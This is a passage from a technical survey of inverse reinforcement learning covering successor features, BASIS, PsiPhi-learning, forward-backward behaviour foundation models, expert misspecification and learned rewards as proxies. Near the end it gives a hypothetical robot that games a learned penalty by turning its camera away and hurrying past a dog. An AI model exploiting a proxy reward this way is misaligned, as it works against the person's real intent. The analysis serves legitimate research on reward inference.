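where ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + …] is the expected discounted total of each feature. These totals are the policy's successor features. Peter Dayan introduced the idea for states in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues extended it to features in 2017. Successor features satisfy their own Bellman equation, ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′, a′)], so a robot can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

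For a given policy, the dynamics of the house affect only ψ, and the goal affects only w. A robot that already knows φ and the expert's ψ can therefore infer her reward by inferring w. With four features, it has to infer four numbers instead of the 400 in the house with 100 states. But ψ depends on the policy, and an expert with a new goal follows a policy that the robot may not have practised.

### What each choice reveals about the weights

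Suppose there are two features, bare floor and daylight, with weights w₁ and w₂. The corridor has ψ = (0.9, 0.2) and the route over the rug has ψ = (0.4, 0.8). The corridor's Q minus the rug route's Q is 0.5w₁ − 0.6w₂. If an exactly optimal expert takes the corridor, this difference can't be negative, so 5w₁ ≥ 6w₂. Half of all possible weights satisfy this, including (1, 0) for someone who likes bare floor and (0, −1) for someone who dislikes daylight.

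Choices elsewhere in the house narrow the range:

| ψ of the action she takes | ψ of the alternative | Condition on the weights | What remains after this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.8) | 5w₁ ≥ 6w₂ | Half of all weights |
| (0.3, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.1) | 4w₂ ≥ w₁ | w₁ between 1.2 and 4 times w₂ |
| (0.6, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | w₁ ≥ 2w₂ | w₁ between 2 and 4 times w₂ |

After the second choice, neither weight can be negative. The scale remains unknown, and zero weights still fit.

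A soft-optimal expert's choices are noisier. If the future entropy bonuses included in her Q are equal after both actions, an expert with w = (1, 0) takes the corridor with probability 0.62, and one with w = (0, 1) takes it with probability 0.35. Seeing the corridor chosen once therefore multiplies the odds in favour of (1, 0) by only 1.8.

With enough observations, each situation gives one equation for the weights. A probability of 0.62 means that 0.5w₁ − 0.6w₂ = 0.5, which both w = (1, 0) and w = (2.2, 1) satisfy, so watching the expert face the same choice a thousand times won't distinguish them. The second situation in the table does distinguish them, because the expert would take the first action with probability 0.45 if w = (1, 0) and 0.59 if w = (2.2, 1). A few demonstrations can therefore determine the weights only if they contain choices that trade off the features in different ways.

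### BASIS: features from tasks with known rewards

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, learn φ and ψ by practising on tasks whose rewards are known. Their method, BASIS, has a pre-training stage:

1. Let the agent practise a task and record its states, actions and rewards.
2. Adjust φ and the task's weights w so that φ·w predicts the rewards.
3. Adjust ψ so that it satisfies its Bellman equation for this φ and ψ·w gives the right Q-values.
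4. Repeat this for all the training tasks, with the same φ and ψ networks but separate weights.

When the expert's demonstrations arrive, BASIS keeps φ fixed and starts w at the average of the training weights. It then adjusts ψ and w together to make the expert's actions more probable, with each action's probability proportional to exp(ψ·w). Another loss term keeps ψ consistent with φ. Without it, ψ could change freely to reproduce the expert's actions, and the reward φ·w would no longer explain them.

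Pre-training requires a simulator and a set of tasks with programmed rewards, but no demonstrations. Abdulhai and colleagues say the method's limitation is that someone must design relevant tasks.

They tested BASIS in a grid where an agent picks coloured fruit, on a three-lane highway and at a roundabout. In the fruit grid, the agent practised picking only red, only orange or only green fruit. The expert then preferred red fruit 80 per cent of the time and orange 20 per cent. The new driving tasks combined a target speed, a following distance and sometimes a preferred lane in ways the training tasks had not.

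Abdulhai and colleagues compared BASIS with IQ-Learn, an imitation method that also yields a reward; inverse Q-learning; and a method with the same network as BASIS that learned from other tasks' demonstrations instead of their rewards. They report that BASIS exceeded the best results of all three with less than a third as many demonstrations. In highway driving, its error in predicting rewards fell below theirs after a single demonstration. It kept to the expert's preferred left lane 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for IQ-Learn.

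BASIS's policy was less impressive in the fruit grid, where it still earned 15 less than the expert's return of 40 after 10,000 demonstrations. Its reward predictions had reached their best accuracy after only 100. Most steps in the grid earn nothing, so the predicted rewards can have a small average error and still be wrong about the fruit. The gap may also arise because BASIS acts on its adjusted ψ instead of training a new policy on the inferred reward.

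Removing either pre-training or successor features from BASIS made its results worse. Without pre-training, it still matched or beat all three competitors in the fruit grid and on the highway, so much of its lead there came from the way it fits demonstrations. Pre-training mattered more at the roundabout, where the version without it did poorly.

### PsiPhi-learning: features from other agents' behaviour

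Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, start from recordings of other agents whose rewards nobody knows. A self-driving car, for example, can watch nearby drivers with different destinations and habits. The observer only has to know which agent produced each recording. The method first fits separate successor features and weights to each agent, so that exp(ψ·w) predicts its actions. It then looks for one set of features φ that explains all the agents' successor features, using the Bellman equation in reverse:

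φ(s, a) ≈ ψ(s, a) − γ ψ(s′, a′).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and one successor feature is 1 for the step onto a red coin and 0 after that. Its value for the step before is then 0.9. The equation gives 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 for the step onto the coin and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the step before, so the method assigns the feature to the coin and not to the route that leads there.

This result depends on having the right ψ, which behaviour alone can't guarantee. Filos and colleagues prove that their method recovers each reward only up to scale and potential shaping. This ambiguity affects BASIS less, because its features were trained to predict real rewards. But in the fruit grid it had 64 features and only three training rewards, so the new weights could also use combinations of features that had never been checked against a known reward.

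To evaluate the inferred rewards, Filos and colleagues trained new agents on them. On a scale where training on the true reward scores 1, these agents scored 0.92 at a roundabout (0.85 for the best other method) and 0.77 in a grid of coloured coins (0.73 for the best other method). In FruitBot, a game played from pixels, they scored 0.35, slightly below behavioural cloning at 0.37. The scores are averages of three runs.

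The full PsiPhi-learning algorithm also lets the agent practise its own task, and requires the shared features to predict the agent's own rewards. This improved its predictions of other drivers. At the roundabout, its accuracy on held-out actions rose to about 95 per cent, compared with a little above 80 per cent for both cloning and the version without practice.

For a new goal, the agent compares the policies it already knows and takes the action with the highest ψ·w under any of them. With w = (1, 1), a policy with ψ = (0.9, 0.2) is worth 1.1 and one with ψ = (0.4, 0.8) is worth 1.2, so the agent follows the second. In the coin grid, the agent scored perfectly on all four combinations of rewards and penalties for red and green coins after one episode of each new task. An imitation method needed 100 episodes for three of them. But the agent received the new task's rewards during its one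 episode and found w by least squares, which is much easier than inferring w from an expert's choices.

### Forward-backward representations

BASIS and PsiPhi-learning both need tasks or agents to learn features from. Forward-backward (FB) representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, instead predict which states the agent will visit. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that FB representations therefore need no separate objective for learning features.

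Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of later visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following a policy. If the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, Q(s, a) is the sum of M(s, a, s′) r(s′) over all s′. In the house with 100 states and four actions, M has 40,000 entries for each policy. An FB model compresses it into two networks, F and B, whose outputs are short lists of numbers:

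M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′, and z is a list of numbers that labels the policy. Substituting this into the sum for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·zᵣ, where zᵣ is the average of r(s)B(s) over the training data.

Training makes policy z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. Given a new reward, the robot only has to calculate the average zᵣ and use the policy with that label, which is optimal if the compression is exact.

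We can also recover a reward from z. F contains the successor features for φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s), where C is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the training data. Each z therefore corresponds to the reward φ(s)·z, as *I-BFM* (2026) states explicitly, so inferring z from a demonstration gives both a policy and a reward.

### Finding z from one demonstration

*Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to choose z from a demonstration. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), the 2024 paper introduced the term "behaviour foundation model" for this kind of model, which learns many behaviours in an environment before it is given a task.

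One method adjusts only z, using gradient steps to maximize the probability of the expert's actions under policy z. This is close to IRL, because each policy is approximately optimal for the reward φ·z. A faster method sets z to the average of B(s) over the states in the demonstration, so it doesn't need the expert's actions. This z corresponds to a reward for each state equal to the share of the expert's time spent there, divided by that state's share of the training data.

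Such a reward can differ from anything the expert wanted. Suppose 10 per cent of the training data is from the corridor and 20 per cent is from the bedroom, while the person with the cup spends 40 per cent of her trip in the corridor and 60 per cent in the bedroom. The corridor's reward is 40/10 = 4 and the bedroom's is 60/20 = 3, so a robot that maximised it exactly would stop in the corridor. The problem is smaller for steady movements such as running, because the expert wants to maintain the demonstrated states, which include speeds.

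Pirotta and colleagues tested the methods on 21 tasks across a maze and three simulated bodies, giving each method one demonstration. They had trained their models only on data from undirected exploration. The scores are percentages of the expert's return, averaged over environments and tasks.

| Method | Score | Time to produce a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 30.9 | 3 h 14 min |
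| Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for expert data and 0 for other data | 70.0 | 7 h 3 min |
| FB, most probable actions | 68.2 | 1 min |
| FB, average of B(s) | 68.8 | Under 5 s |

The two FB methods roughly matched the strongest of the conventional methods that train anew for each demonstration, and took far less time, not counting the pre-training that each new environment requires. Choosing among FB policies also scored more than twice as high as ordinary cloning. Even one demonstration can be enough to pick out a good policy when nearly all the candidates pursue some goal competently.

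A third FB method scored 76.6 by always aiming for the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration, but it can only retrace that demonstration and provides no reusable reward. Pirotta and colleagues also note that flaws in the pre-trained model can keep the policy below the expert's level even with unlimited demonstrations. They scored policies in the environment used for pre-training, so their results don't show how accurate the implied rewards were or whether those rewards would transfer.

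### Humanoid control and changed dynamics

*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) reports that, at the end of 2024, FB models had only been shown to work on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion. Humanoid bodies are harder because random exploration mostly produces falls. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) adds that when F and B have few dimensions and the data cover few situations, an FB model tends to collapse to a few policies. A demonstration then can't identify the goal, because many values of z lead to the same behaviour.

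To address this, Tirinzoni and colleagues also train the model on recordings of human movement. The model converts each recording into a z by averaging B over its states, and a classifier rewards policy z for visiting states like those in the recording. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid with 23 actuated body parts. It can track a motion, reach a pose or maximise a hand-written reward function without further training, and they report that it is competitive with methods trained for each task.

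This remedy complicates reward inference. Policy z now maximises φ·z plus a bonus for resembling human movement, so φ·z alone may not explain a demonstration that policy z reproduces well. Tirinzoni and colleagues also acknowledge that the people in motion recordings may not be pursuing any fixed goal.

Later work builds on the same approach. *BFM-Zero* (2025) combines practice in a simulator with recorded behaviour to produce a humanoid controller that accepts either a reward or a motion to track. *P-BFM* (2026) separates the intended behaviour from the terrain, so the same z produces different movements on different terrain. *CrossBFM* (2026) learns a space of behaviours that several humanoid bodies share.

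A robot that moves to another house can keep w if the features mean the same thing there, but it needs new successor features because its actions lead to different places. FB models have the same weakness because F describes visits under the old dynamics. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) finds that the standard ways of inferring z are brittle when the dynamics change. It proposes choosing z for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics, without repeating pre-training. In its experiments, this method was significantly more robust than standard inference.

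### When the reward lies outside the feature space

All these methods assume that some combination of the learned features gives the expert's reward. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) describes a humanoid controller based on BFM-Zero where this assumption fails. The controller's B network receives only the robot's own position, posture and movement, so no choice of z can represent a reward for moving a cube, opening a door or pressing with a certain force.

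If the reward is known but outside the feature space, the FB formula replaces it with the closest combination of features, by least squares over the training data. Suppose a person dislikes being near the dog, with a reward of −1 for each step near it, but the only features are bare floor and rug. If the dog was nearby in 80 per cent of the training steps on the rug and none of those on bare floor, the formula gives the rug a reward of −0.8. The robot will then avoid an empty rug but walk past a dog on bare floor. Inferring the weights from her behaviour can lead to the same substitution if she avoids the rug whenever the dog is lying on it.

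Small errors in approximating the reward can also add up. Filos and colleagues include this error in their bound on the loss when an agent chooses among known policies. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step adds 2.4 to the bound, in a task where the largest possible return might be 10. The bound is conservative, and a policy that is exactly optimal for the approximate reward would lose at most 0.2.

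Most of the experiments use tasks that satisfy the assumption. In the fruit grid, a preference for red over orange is a mixture of two training rewards, and Abdulhai and colleagues state that they expect the features to work for tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. On the highway, letting φ change during inference made little difference. That supports keeping φ fixed for this task, but doesn't show that adjusting it would make inference work for a task outside the space.

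Whether a new goal is a mixture of old ones can depend on how the programmer writes the reward. If a driver's penalty is the squared distance from a target speed, three features (the speed, its square and a constant) cover every possible target. If she instead earns a reward only when she is within 1 m/s of the target, practising with targets of 25 and 30 m/s provides no feature for a target of 28 m/s.

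A missing feature sometimes makes the expert's choices look contradictory. Suppose the expert makes the first two choices in the table above, and then prefers an action with ψ = (0.2, 0.3) to one with ψ = (0.5, 0.5). The differences in ψ for these three choices are (0.5, −0.6), (−0.2, 0.8) and (−0.3, −0.2), which add up to zero. If the expert is optimal, only w = (0, 0) is consistent with all three choices, which would mean that she cares about neither feature. If she is soft-optimal, the log-odds of the three choices must also add up to zero. But if she makes each choice with probability 0.8, they add up to 4.2, so no weights fit.

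The observer can also compare the fitted weights with a policy that predicts her actions from the whole state. Suppose the dog lies on the rug during half of her trips, and she crosses the rug with probability 0.9 when it is free and 0.1 when the dog is there. Without a feature for the dog, the weights can do no better than predict 0.5 every time. A policy that uses the dog's position predicts her choices much better on held-out trips. But even an observer who already suspected the dog and knew both probabilities would need about eight trips, on average, to favour that explanation by 20 to one. Two trips would favour it by only about two to one. If the recorded state doesn't include the dog, her choices look random.

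These checks are still needed when a method estimates its uncertainty about the weights. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) learns a small set of features for Atari games, then uses preferences between demonstrations to infer the weights. The method draws 100,000 possible rewards in five minutes on a laptop. But all of these rewards use the same features, so with more data they can converge on a wrong reward.

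Adding features makes it more likely that the space contains the expert's reward, but also leaves more weights to infer. Filos and colleagues, who used between 4 and 64 features, found that too few couldn't express the differences between agents' rewards, but that extra features did little harm with a penalty on large weights. A separate feature for every state and action can represent any reward, but the robot must then again infer 400 numbers from two trips.

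## When the model of the expert is wrong

Even if the learned features cover everything the person cares about, an observer must assume how she turns rewards into actions. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this error behavioural misspecification, as distinct from using a model too limited to represent her policy or Q-function. Once the observer has chosen a normalisation, the data still imply a definite reward, but it need not be hers, however many demonstrations there are.

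### The usual models of an expert

Most methods assume that the expert is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions according to the ordinary optimal Q-function, and a parameter β sets how reliably she picks good ones. A soft-optimal expert's Q-function also includes the entropy bonuses she expects later, so she values having many options.

The same choice can imply different rewards under the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single action worth 1, and another leads to a room with four actions worth 0 each. The task ends after one action in either room. Without discounting, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 picks the first door with probability 0.73. For a soft-optimal expert, the second room has a value of log 4, or 1.39, so she picks the second door with probability 0.60. An observer who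 thought she was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly conclude from her choices that the second room offers more reward.

### A habit read as a preference

All these models treat mistakes as absent or random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the person used to keep her tray in the study and still walks through the study on 80 per cent of her trips, out of habit. The detour takes two extra steps with a reward of −1 each and gains her nothing. If we treat the route as a single choice by a soft-optimal expert, the detour's Q must be higher by log 4, or 1.39, so we would infer that passing through the study is worth 2 + 1.39 = 3.39 to her. A robot with this reward would carry the tea through the study in the next house too.

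*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say she underestimated the work. A model in which people make only random mistakes can't distinguish her from someone who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming a specific bias doesn't necessarily help, because an observer who assumed she overvalues short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

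A bias can even be informative if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

### Beliefs and preferences

According to Rawat and Rust, economists and IRL researchers both assume that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. A choice therefore depends on both beliefs and preferences. Suppose the person's behaviour shows that crossing a slippery tile has a Q-value 2 lower than walking around it. This implies that a spill lowers her reward by 10 if she believes she would spill the tea with probability 0.2, but by 200 if she believes the probability is 0.01.

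An observer who knows that the true probability of a spill is 0.01, and assumes that the expert knows it too, will infer that a spill costs 200, even if she is only overestimating the risk. On that tile, the robot would behave as she does. But on a wet staircase where the probability of a spill is 0.5, it would accept a detour costing up to 100 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example where the two explanations imply opposite rewards. Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. She acts rationally in both cases. Seeing her play when she knows Bob's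 cards would help distinguish the explanations, provided that she has the same goal in both games and still pursues it sensibly.

Economists accept the rationality assumption because it lets them predict the effects of changes that have never happened. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that economists can learn little from past behaviour alone about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and used them to predict that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut emissions. If the owners' choices partly reflected mistaken beliefs, both the estimated preferences and the predicted benefits could be wrong.

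### Many pairs of planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all of a person's biases. A planner p and a reward R explain her behaviour if p(R) is her policy. Their argument that nobody can recover R from behaviour alone runs as follows:

1. At best, the observer knows the person's entire policy and her environment.
2. For every reward there is a planner that produces this policy, so the policy alone rules out no reward.
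3. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are almost as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The correct pair is more complicated, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes.
5. A preference for simple explanations therefore favours absurd pairs over the correct one.

The second premise needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs her policy. For the third, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can generate her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into each of these pairs:

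| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows her policy | 0 everywhere |
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else |

If the rational pair is correct, the person with the cup takes the corridor because she likes it. If the anti-rational pair is correct, she hates the corridor but always fails to avoid it, so a helpful robot should cross the rug. Unlike the shaping ambiguity that remains under a correct expert model, this ambiguity affects what the robot should do even in her own house.

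If the expert's planner is unknown, watching her in more environments can't show whether her reward is R or −R. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward R as p treats −R. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with R in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an agent follows when it knows nothing about the true reward, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

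The third premise holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a difference of only 20 bits makes one pair about a million times as likely as another. The proof doesn't show which pair such a difference would favour.

The fourth premise is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that biases vary between people and situations, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes. The problem of reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the correct pair of planner and reward were very simple, reversing both would take only a little more code.

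### Assumptions that exclude the absurd pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible reward, and that observation alone cannot justify these assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where she is going wrong, so people must already share such assumptions. Assuming that the person usually acts roughly in her own interest rules out the anti-rational pair, but it doesn't show whether her walk through the study is a habit or a preference.

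Other kinds of data can help with such cases. If the expert says that she wants to reach the bedroom quickly and then walks through the study, the robot has evidence that her route is a habit, assuming that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider examining how an agent makes decisions. If Alice were a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called whenever it was above one half, we could tell from the code that she wanted money. But we would need to know what the program's variables stand for, and this is much harder to work out for a human brain.

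An observer can also consider only planners with biases from a short list. For example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. People would switch like this if they discounted hyperbolically, which means discounting the near future especially steeply, but not if they had a constant discount factor. An IRL method can include such a bias, but it can still infer a badly wrong reward function if the person's actual bias is not on the list.

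### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far an expert can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They assume unlimited data and consider two standards. The inferred reward must either have the same optimal policies as the true one, or rank all policies in the same order. For a known environment, they prove these conditions:

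| Assumed model | When the optimal policies are guaranteed to be right | When the whole ranking is guaranteed to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using every optimal action | Only if the model is exactly right | Never, even if the model is exactly right |
| Boltzmann-rational | In every state, the expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | The expert is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
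| Soft-optimal | Her policy is soft-optimal for some reward with the same optimal policies as hers | The expert is soft-optimal, with any weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann-rational model can therefore handle very irregular mistakes if we only need the best policy. It doesn't matter how often a person confuses the second-best and worst actions, as long as the best action is still her most common choice in every state. Her habit of walking through the study violates this condition.

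A wrong β or entropy weight is harmless if the true value is the same in every state, because the error then only rescales the reward. Suppose instead that the person's entropy weight is 0.5 near the dog, where she is careful, and 2 elsewhere. If one action is better than another by 1 in both places, an observer who assumes a weight of 1 everywhere will infer a difference of 2 near the dog and 0.5 elsewhere. The robot would then give choices near the dog four times too much weight relative to other choices.

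### Small errors that can have large effects

The theorems in the table do not distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between rewards. They remove differences due to shaping and S′-redistribution, scale each non-trivial reward to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

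For the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, the error is guaranteed to stay within ε exactly when the expert always behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of her own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar assumption and proves that the learned reward then transfers as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from estimation error. But behaviour that looks almost right may not meet this condition. Skalse and Abate prove three negative results:

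- **Small changes in the policy.** Suppose behaviour changes continuously with the reward, and the possible rewards include all those of some fixed length. Then no limit on the change in the policy, however strict, guarantees an error below 1.
- **A wrong discount factor.** Suppose potential shaping doesn't affect the model's predictions, and the expert's actions affect where she goes. Then no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.
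- **Wrong transition probabilities.** The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities if S′-redistribution doesn't affect the model's predictions.

The discount and transition results apply to all three standard models, and the policy result applies to the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal ones.

The policy result is less alarming than it sounds. If the corridor's Q is higher than the rug's by 0.01, a soft-optimal expert takes the corridor with probability 0.5025. If it is lower by 0.01, the probability is 0.4975. The policies are nearly identical even though the preferences are opposite, but confusing them loses only 0.01 in value in that house. A small error also does little damage when the preference is clear, since changing the observed probability from 0.88 to 0.87 changes the inferred difference from about 2 to 1.9.

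A wrong discount factor can do more harm. In the two-state example, suppose the expert has a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of zero everywhere, so she chooses evenly between staying and moving. An observer who assumes 0.51 can explain this with any state values, including 0 for state 1 and 1,000 for state 2. The inferred rewards then offset those values exactly at a discount factor of 0.51. A robot that uses these rewards with the correct factor of 0.5 faces a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in state 2, so it would avoid that state even though the expert doesn't mind it.

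Transition errors have a similar effect. Suppose the reward for crossing a tile is 1,000 if the crossing is dry and −1,000 if it causes a spill. An observer who thinks the tile causes a spill half the time would calculate an average reward of zero. If the true probability is 0.51, the average is −20.

Both examples need very large rewards that almost cancel. With a value of 10 for state 2 instead of 1,000, the penalty would be only 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. Their theorems describe the worst case but not how often it occurs. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 experiments that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate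 models reduce them.

### Learning the expert's biases from many tasks

If a person has the same biases in every task, an observer might learn them by looking at the tasks together. Shah and colleagues tested this idea, assuming that the expert plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption is not enough by itself, because an anti-rational planner, which minimizes reward, still fits every task if the rewards are reversed. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards of some tasks or that the expert is close to optimal.

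The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. When some tasks had known rewards, the method trained the network on 7,000 of them to reproduce the expert's behaviour. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards of 1,000 other tasks until the network's output matched the expert's behaviour. When no rewards were known, the method first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the expert's behaviour on 8,000 tasks.

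Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of expert on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One expert was optimal, and one planned only a few steps ahead. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of them foresaw its own temptations. The last two were overconfident or underconfident about the most likely outcome of each move. Each kind had a version with random mistakes and one without. The table shows the reward an agent earned by planning optimally for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible reward, averaged over the six experts in each group.

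| Method | Without random mistakes | With random mistakes | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal expert | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from optimal planning | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
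| Exact planning, assumes an optimal expert | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption when all methods used the same kind of network, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the network planner's errors outweighed this benefit. Their conclusion holds for experts who made no random mistakes. Exact planning did best for them, even though most were biased. For experts who did make random mistakes, the learned planners did much better than exact planning. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that allows for such mistakes.

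Predicting behaviour accurately doesn't guarantee useful rewards. The version without the optimal start correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal expert's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with that start. Yet the first version's inferred rewards were almost useless. Exact planning predicted 25.7 per cent of the same expert's actions, partly because several actions were often equally good, but the rewards inferred with it earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum. Checking a reward against held-out demonstrations therefore can't reveal that the planner is wrong.

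Observing a person in many tasks can help to identify her biases if they stay the same across tasks and the observer either has some independent reason to think she is competent or knows some of her goals. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of constant biases very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. They used simulated experts on thousands of tasks, and did not test whether a planner learned this way would help with two demonstrations from a real person.

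### Experts with known limits

An observer may know roughly how well someone performs without knowing what mistakes she makes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses such knowledge to combine demonstrations from several imperfect experts. For each expert, the observer sets an upper limit on the gap between her return and the best possible return. The method keeps every reward function under which all the experts stay within their limits.

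Suppose three people each walk through the same three rooms. In each room, one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, and the observer doesn't know which, so there are eight possible reward functions. Each person chooses wrongly in a different room and gets 2 out of 3. If the observer knows that nobody falls short of the maximum by more than 1, only the true reward function fits. Reversing the values in one room would make two of the people fall short by 2, reversing them in two rooms would make one person fall short by 3, and reversing them in all three would make everyone fall short by 2. The observer can therefore work out the best behaviour even though nobody demonstrated it.

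The limits serve as a normative assumption, and the result depends on them. With a limit of 2, five of the eight rewards would fit, including the one that is wrong in every room. A limit of 0.5 would rule out all eight, including the true one.

Kim and colleagues prove more general results, assuming that the stated limits never exclude the true rewards. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, and measure returns as averages in which later steps count less. A new expert will certainly narrow the set if her limit is below α/n, where α is the discounted share of her time spent on state-action pairs that nobody has demonstrated before and n is the number of pairs already demonstrated. This condition is demanding, since an α of 0.2 and an n of 50 require a limit below 0.004, but an expert with a higher limit can still narrow the set.

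They also bound how far the optimal policy could fall short under any reward left in the set. The bound is small if the experts' limits are small and some mixture of the experts visits states and takes actions about as often as the optimal policy does. Even without such a mixture, the shortfall is at most δ if the experts' limits exclude every reward that would make it larger, which requires some of the limits to be nearly exact.

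Kim and colleagues construct cases in which their own error bound is as small as desired, but two other methods for imperfect experts, maximum entropy IRL and one based on ranking the experts, still return rewards whose error never falls below a fixed level. Maximum entropy IRL tends to assign high rewards to whatever the experts do often, including common mistakes. Ranking methods need some experts to be better than others, so they would learn nothing from the three equally good people in the example.

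Kim and colleagues report that their method also outperformed the baselines in a grid environment and in fine-tuning a language model. But constant rewards still fit any group of experts, so the method needs another rule for choosing a useful reward from those that fit. Someone also has to supply the limits, so an observer who has seen a person demonstrate a task twice would have to know how well she did before knowing what she was trying to achieve.

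## The learned reward as a proxy for the expert's intent

Even if the robot has the right features and the right model of the person with the cup, it acts on a reward that explains her behaviour, which may differ from what she wants. She slowed down near the dog on both trips to avoid tripping over it, but a penalty for moving fast while a dog is in view would explain this perfectly too. A robot that minimised this penalty could turn its camera away and hurry past the dog, and her two trips don't rule this out.

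A learned reward is a proxy reward when an agent optimises it in place of what the expert wants. If further training raises the proxy reward but makes the outcome worse for the expert, the agent is over-optimising the proxy.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the user's last choice. In the household, A could be the corridor, B the rug and C the back stairs, and two trips through the corridor would fit both orders equally well.

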